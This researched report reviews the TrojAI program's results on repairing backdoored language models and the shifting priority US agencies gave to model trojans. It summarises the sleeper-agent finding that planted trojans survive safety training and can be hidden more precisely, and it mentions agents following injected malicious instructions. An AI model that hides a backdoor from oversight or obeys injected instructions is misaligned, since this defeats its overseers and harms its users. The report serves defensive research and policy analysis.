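NIST tested repairs on language models in October 2024. The 21 hidden models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. NIST aimed for an attack success rate (ASR) of about 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 in the trojaned ones. According to NIST, each repair had one hour of computing per model and no access to the prompts used for scoring. The table shows the best result from each of the seven entrants by late December 2024, as reported by Reese and colleagues.

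| Rank | ASR after repair | MMLU after repair, all models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 0.58 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.52 | 0.507 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.59 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.59 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.55 | 0.418 |
| 6 | 41% | 0.25 | 0.298 |
| 7 | 58% | 0.23 | 0.224 |

Even the best score, 0.520, overstates how well the repairs worked. The separate MMLU averages for trojaned and clean models imply that 12 of the 21 were trojaned and 9 were clean, so returning every model untouched would have scored about 0.43. By that reckoning, the winner averaged less than 0.2 on the trojaned models, and their triggers still worked two-thirds of the time after its repairs. The example program that NIST supplies as a template placed third.

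The two lowest entries reduced the attack success rate, but they also cut MMLU accuracy to about 0.25, the score expected from random guessing. The models were mostly useless, and their trojans still worked on about half the triggered prompts.

The results were probably poor partly because the teams had only two models to learn from, compared with 287 in the image round. Language models may also be harder to repair. Reese and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models with deliberately planted trojans that survived standard safety training. The trojans persisted most in the largest models, and training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behavior without removing it.

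### No proof that a model is clean

NIST could compute Fidelity because its staff had planted the trojans and knew the triggers. A buyer who doesn't know the triggers can measure how much a repair reduces accuracy, but can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) before or after it. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot guarantee that a trojan is completely removed, and they list provable guarantees as a goal for future research.

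Guarantees do exist for some mathematically simple tasks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how to neutralize backdoors without detecting them, using a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 3 and 4, the user picks a random number, say 50, and asks the program for 3 + 50, which is 53, and 4 − 50, which is 54. The user then asks for 53 + 54, which gives 7. Each attempt makes three requests, so it fails at most 45% of the time, and the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right.

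The same idea works on a model whose correct answers are close to, say, a linear function of the input. An attacker gains little by corrupting the answer to one chosen input, because the defender ignores that answer and reconstructs the correct one from the model's answers to random inputs. The defender needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about how the model was built.

The guarantee depends instead on the structure of the true answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for cases where the true answers are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to certain simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees, and showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Nobody knows such a formula for recognizing stop signs or answering questions in English, so the method can't yet certify the models that TrojAI worked on.

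Practical repairs have continued to improve. In February 2026 the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a competition to remove backdoors from models, announced a winning score of 90.98 out of 100 on a measure that combines usefulness with backdoor removal. The organizers' baseline, which averages the weights of several backdoored models, scored 81.15, but a buyer with only one suspect model couldn't use it. Models the organizers trained on clean data scored 87.45, so a repaired model can outscore a clean one on this measure and still contain part of its trojan.

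## How much priority US agencies gave the threat

The TrojAI teams stopped work in December 2024 and the program ended, although nobody could guarantee that a trojan had been removed from a model. Agencies seldom rank threats publicly, so readers have to infer how seriously officials took trojans from how they set up the program and what its managers said.

### A small program in basic research

The U.S. Army Research Office filed the 2019 solicitation under "Basic Scientific Research" and wrote that it focused on basic research as federal rules define it, meaning work to increase scientific understanding rather than to develop a practical application. An agency that expected to encounter trojaned models within a year would more naturally have bought a scanner or paid engineers to build one.

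The label is weaker evidence than it looks, because federal funding categories depend mostly on which agency awards the money, and the Army Research Office funds basic science whatever the topic. Less than three months earlier, DARPA had issued *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for research on protecting AI from deceptive inputs, under its usual category, "Research and Technology Development". The TrojAI work was also more practical than its label suggests. Teams had to deliver software that ran without their involvement and was documented well enough for the public to use, and they could have it tested as often as weekly.

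The staffing plan is better evidence. The Army Research Office expected the program to support 8 to 10 senior researchers at a fifth of their time and 16 to 20 graduate students or postdocs a year across all the winning teams. The senior researchers' time adds up to about two full-time people, so the plan was for roughly 18 to 22 full-time staff.

IARPA gave no budget in its 2024 announcement about the program or in its fact sheet, but the staffing plan allows a rough estimate. Assuming a student or postdoc costs $100,000 a year with overhead and a full-time senior researcher costs $400,000, labor would come to between $2.2 million and $2.8 million a year. This excludes travel, computing and the separate test team, which trained more than 47,000 models over the life of the program.

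One contractor's part of ReSCIND, a later IARPA program that applies psychology to defending computer networks, was larger than the plan for all of TrojAI. According to HigherGov, a service that tracks federal contracts, SRI won a four-year ReSCIND contract in January 2024 worth up to $25.4 million, with an average staff of 31 full-time people. This is a rough comparison between a single contract, perhaps an unusually large one, and a plan made five years earlier. The government had also committed only $10.2 million of the contract's maximum by mid-2025.

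IARPA's commitment in 2019 was also limited because the second year's money depended on satisfactory work and available funds, and the government reserved the right to make no awards. These are ordinary clauses, but they meant that IARPA could have dropped the subject after 12 months. The program also started slowly. The draft came out in December 2018, the office planned to choose the winners by September 1, 2019, and work began in 2020.

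The 2019 figures reflect what officials were willing to spend at the start. TrojAI almost certainly outgrew the plan, because it ran for more than twice as long as intended and went on to train large language models. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much the threat mattered to IARPA by 2024.

### The extension, the malware rounds and the end

IARPA had left room for the 2022 extension from the beginning, so it may not be a sign of growing concern. FedScoop's *Intelligence agency wants software to thwart AI trojan attacks* reported that the draft solicitation provided for one year, an optional second year and possibly more work after that. In April 2019 IARPA's director, Stacey Dixon, still expected the program to last about two years, according to Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019).

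Reese and colleagues write that the program turned to removing trojans because researchers, companies and government officials had become interested in it. Language models probably had little to do with the extension, because IARPA granted it in 2022, the year before the program could begin work on large language models.

The malware rounds are better evidence of what the staff had come to worry about. None of the six example stages in the 2019 plan involved security software, but after the extension six datasets did. They contained 2,568 models, or 13% of all the models the program released. Unlike the stop sign attack that was the standard example in 2019, an attack on a malware filter doesn't depend on self-driving cars. Reese and colleagues also changed the standard example. Their final report opens with an AI that detects intruders on a computer network, and an attacker who has poisoned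 its training data so that his own traffic gets through.

That worry is more realistic but still hypothetical. The test team trained small networks on public data, some of it more than ten years old, and nothing in those rounds suggests that an agency was worried about a particular system it was using.

Kristopher Reese and colleagues write that "it feels that TrojAI is ending too soon", and add that other programs at DARPA and IARPA, which they don't name, are looking to pick up the work. The program's end is poor evidence of low priority, since IARPA pays for research for a limited time and then hands over the results. It matters more that, as the program closed, Reese was still hoping that some organization would take on the job of vetting models before the government bought them, which suggests that none had.

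### Work done in public

The Army Research Office planned for unusual openness. It wanted the detectors' source code in a public repository, and it let foreign universities apply. IARPA was to communicate with the teams about their research through a shared Slack workspace and an email list, and according to the solicitation, these records would become public after the program. NIST let anybody enter the contest, which it describes as a way "to get ahead of potential threats" and to deal with nightmare scenarios before they happen.

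TrojAI's public leaderboard and code are consistent with a threat that officials expected in the future. Attackers can use them to learn which trojans the software finds and which it misses. If the intelligence agencies had known of trojaned models in their own systems, they would have had good reason to keep that information secret.

The openness of TrojAI is only a mild sign that officials saw no emergency. Openness is common in this kind of work. Reese and colleagues call it a hallmark of how IARPA approaches hard problems, and university researchers expect to publish. Openness also doesn't rule out an urgent threat, since the government regularly publicizes software flaws that hackers are already exploiting so that users can fix them. And if an agency had a secret program on trojans, the public one would look the same.

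The program partly succeeded in getting other people to work on the problem. Reese told SIGNAL Media that its teams had produced just over 150 publications. He also said that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, who had no part in the program, used its data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents and presented the work at a Black Hat conference. Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped to involve outside researchers more than they did.

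### An early investment or a good test

The program's managers described it as an early investment. At a panel in July 2019, Jeff Alstott compared AI with the computer systems of the 1970s and 80s, whose builders focused on making them work and left security for later. The government has been dealing with the consequences ever since. "I'm trying to avoid us being permanently insecure in the AI world," he said, according to FCW's *How to train your algorithm* (2019). This is an argument for acting before attacks come, even if no trojans exist yet, because security is hard to add once everyone depends on the technology.

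Reese's statements five years later are consistent with this. In IARPA's February 2024 announcement he called trojans "an increasingly realistic threat". He told SIGNAL Media that they had been a nascent threat when the program started, and suggested they would become more real as AI spread into critical infrastructure. Both managers had a program to defend, so neither was a neutral judge of its importance. But Alstott gave his reason before there were any results to justify, and it fits the modest 2019 plan. Funding a handful of professors and their students is about what one would expect from an agency that thinks a problem will matter later.

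IARPA's written statements are less useful for judging whether official opinion changed. Its fact sheet, revised in November 2024, still described research on trojans as being at a "nascent stage", with most attacks "currently undetectable or unknown". By then the program alone had published well over 100 papers. Reese and colleagues write that the field was in its infancy when TrojAI began and established by the time it ended. The most likely explanation is that the revision left old wording in place.

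Trojans also suited a research contest unusually well, which may be part of the reason IARPA chose them. In most of computer security, nobody knows how many attacks go unnoticed, so it is hard to measure how good a defense is. But the TrojAI test team planted the trojans itself and knew the right answer for every model, so the solicitation could set an exact goal for each stage. Teams gave probabilities and received a log score, which the Army Research Office noted was already familiar to machine learning researchers. This is much like a forecasting tournament, and Alstott's work at IARPA included forecasting in science and technology.

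The solicitation also shows an interest in the problem for its own sake. Under the heading "Opportunities for new science", the office suggested that trojans and accidental errors might distort a network's boundary between two classes in different ways, and that a method might distinguish trojans from errors.

Some of the program's choices make more sense for research than for protection. The planned rounds with rare trojans would have been the most useful to an agency that screens its purchases, but they apparently never ran. Reese and colleagues also mention models on public repositories that run malicious code when loaded, an attack criminals were already using. Those models contained no hidden trigger and fell outside the program's subject. An agency that only wanted to stop the most pressing attacks on AI models would have started with that one.

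No official has said on record that IARPA picked trojans because they were easy to test, and the program often made its tests messier to make them realistic. The staff checked that each altered PDF was still a valid file, and in one agent round they used triggers that could appear by chance. They would have had no reason to do this if they cared only about a tidy benchmark.

The two explanations are compatible. Early investment is the better-supported reason for having the program, since officials gave that reason at the time and the program's size is consistent with it. The appeal of a clean test better explains the program's design, including the sets in which half the models were trojaned. It may also be part of why the program addressed trojans rather than other future threats, but this is a guess.

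### Trojans among the other worries of 2019

Intelligence officials were looking into several weaknesses of AI at the time. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for a workshop in Berkeley on December 11 and 12, 2018, a few days after IARPA posted the TrojAI draft. The National Academies' *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (2019) records the workshop, which was about adversarial attacks and anomalies in general.

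IARPA introduced TrojAI's sister program, SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems), at the same proposers' day, according to MeriTalk's *IARPA Sets Proposers Day Session for Two AI Related Programs*. SAILS was to study how AI models leak private information. Dixon gave the example of someone who takes a facial recognition program and works back to the faces in its training data. She said of the two programs' subjects, "These are certain areas that we hadn't seen too much research".

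Her remark explains much about why IARPA chose trojans. Adversarial examples, which need no tampering with the model, were the better-known problem, and DARPA was addressing them through GARD. The two programs were so close in time that the first summaries of GARD proposals were due on the day of TrojAI's proposers' day. Johns Hopkins APL, one of TrojAI's test partners, also said that attacks during training were getting less attention than attacks on finished models. IARPA may have thought adversarial examples were the greater danger and still funded work on trojans because fewer people were studying them. A research agency chooses topics where it thinks an extra dollar will do the most good, so the existence of TrojAI doesn't show that officials considered trojans the greatest threat.

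Martin Stanley, a senior adviser at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, also spoke to FCW at the July 2019 event but had a different worry. He warned about managers who train a model for one task and then use it for another. This failure needs no attacker, and it was presumably much more common.

President Trump's February 2019 order on AI came closer to TrojAI's concern. FCW reported that the order's aims included giving agencies access to "high quality and fully traceable federal data, models and resources". Anyone who can trace a model back to its maker and its data has less need to inspect it for trojans. TrojAI instead assumed that the buyer knows nothing about the model's past.

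In September 2023, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about other dangers. He had worked at the White House and the National Security Council and was by then a senior information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, but he was giving his own views. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) recommended six actions. Two dealt with synthesizing genetic material, because he feared AI could help a lone attacker cause a pandemic. The other four concerned large computing clusters, the theft of American models, independent assessment of the most powerful models, and a protected way for companies to share safety problems.

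When TrojAI's first manager spoke to senators about AI and national security in 2023, he didn't mention trojans. This shouldn't count for much, because his subject was the danger from very capable models and he no longer spoke for the government. An independent assessment could include a search for trojans, and companies might well want to share news of any they found. But he had a few minutes to tell senators what mattered most, and by then he had more pressing examples.

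### From poisoned data to foreign models

In 2025 several agencies published documents that covered trojans among other subjects. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies backdoors as a kind of poisoning attack. It also covers evasion (which includes adversarial examples), attacks on privacy and, for generative models, attacks through the prompt. NIST wrote the taxonomy to give people a common vocabulary and didn't rank the attacks by urgency, so it shows at most that trojans had become a standard kind of attack to include.

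In May 2025 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI, together with agencies from allied countries, issued advice on protecting the data used in AI systems. It focused on three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and data that gradually stops resembling the real world. The agencies recommended recording where data came from, checking that files haven't changed, and using digital signatures, among other steps. The Army Research Office had called similar defenses impractical in 2019, but they are more feasible for the organizations this advice addressed, which handle their own data. The agencies also had no widely used trojan detector to recommend instead.

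DARPA's newer program, SABER, pays for a "red team", a group that plays the attacker, to try to break AI systems of the sort the military would use on a battlefield. Poisoning is one of several methods the team could try. SABER may be among the programs that Reese and colleagues had in mind as successors. However, TrojAI's goal was to detect whether a given model contained a trojan, while SABER's red team is meant to find out whether a whole system can withstand an attacker by any route.

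The White House gave backdoors more prominence in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to evaluate the risks of using adversaries' AI systems in the American economy, including possible backdoors. In 2019 the suspected adversary had been an unnamed person who tampers with someone else's data or model, but in the plan it was the model's developer.

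CAISI published its first evaluation of a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, that September. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks. CAISI also tested how easily users could get past the models' safety rules and how often the answers repeated the Chinese government's positions. These tests measure a model's ordinary behavior and don't show whether DeepSeek's models contain a hidden trigger, since a model can be easy to hijack simply because its developer spent little on security.

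Lawmakers have raised the same concern. The opening statement at a House hearing on AI security warned about AI coding tools, especially when they run on foreign models that "we cannot fully vet", according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The statement also covered software agents that act on their own across government and company networks.

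The political worry has moved toward foreign models, while the technical advice is still mostly about data. The change is smaller than it first appears, because Alstott was already warning in 2019 that developers often take a neural network from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that the network's supply chain is "long, vast and very difficult to track". But officials now name the countries they distrust, and the suspect models are now good and cheap enough for American companies to want them.

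This shift makes TrojAI's results less useful. The detectors worked best against a stranger who tampers with a well-known model, which was the main fear when the program began. They offer much less to an official who has to decide whether to trust a model that comes straight from its maker. A foreign developer could plant a trojan in its own model during the original training, which the language model rounds did not cover, and there would be no clean version to compare with. Purdue's scanner, BAIT, doesn't need a clean version, but it looks for a fixed reply, and a trojan that makes a coding tool write subtly insecure programs doesn't produce one.
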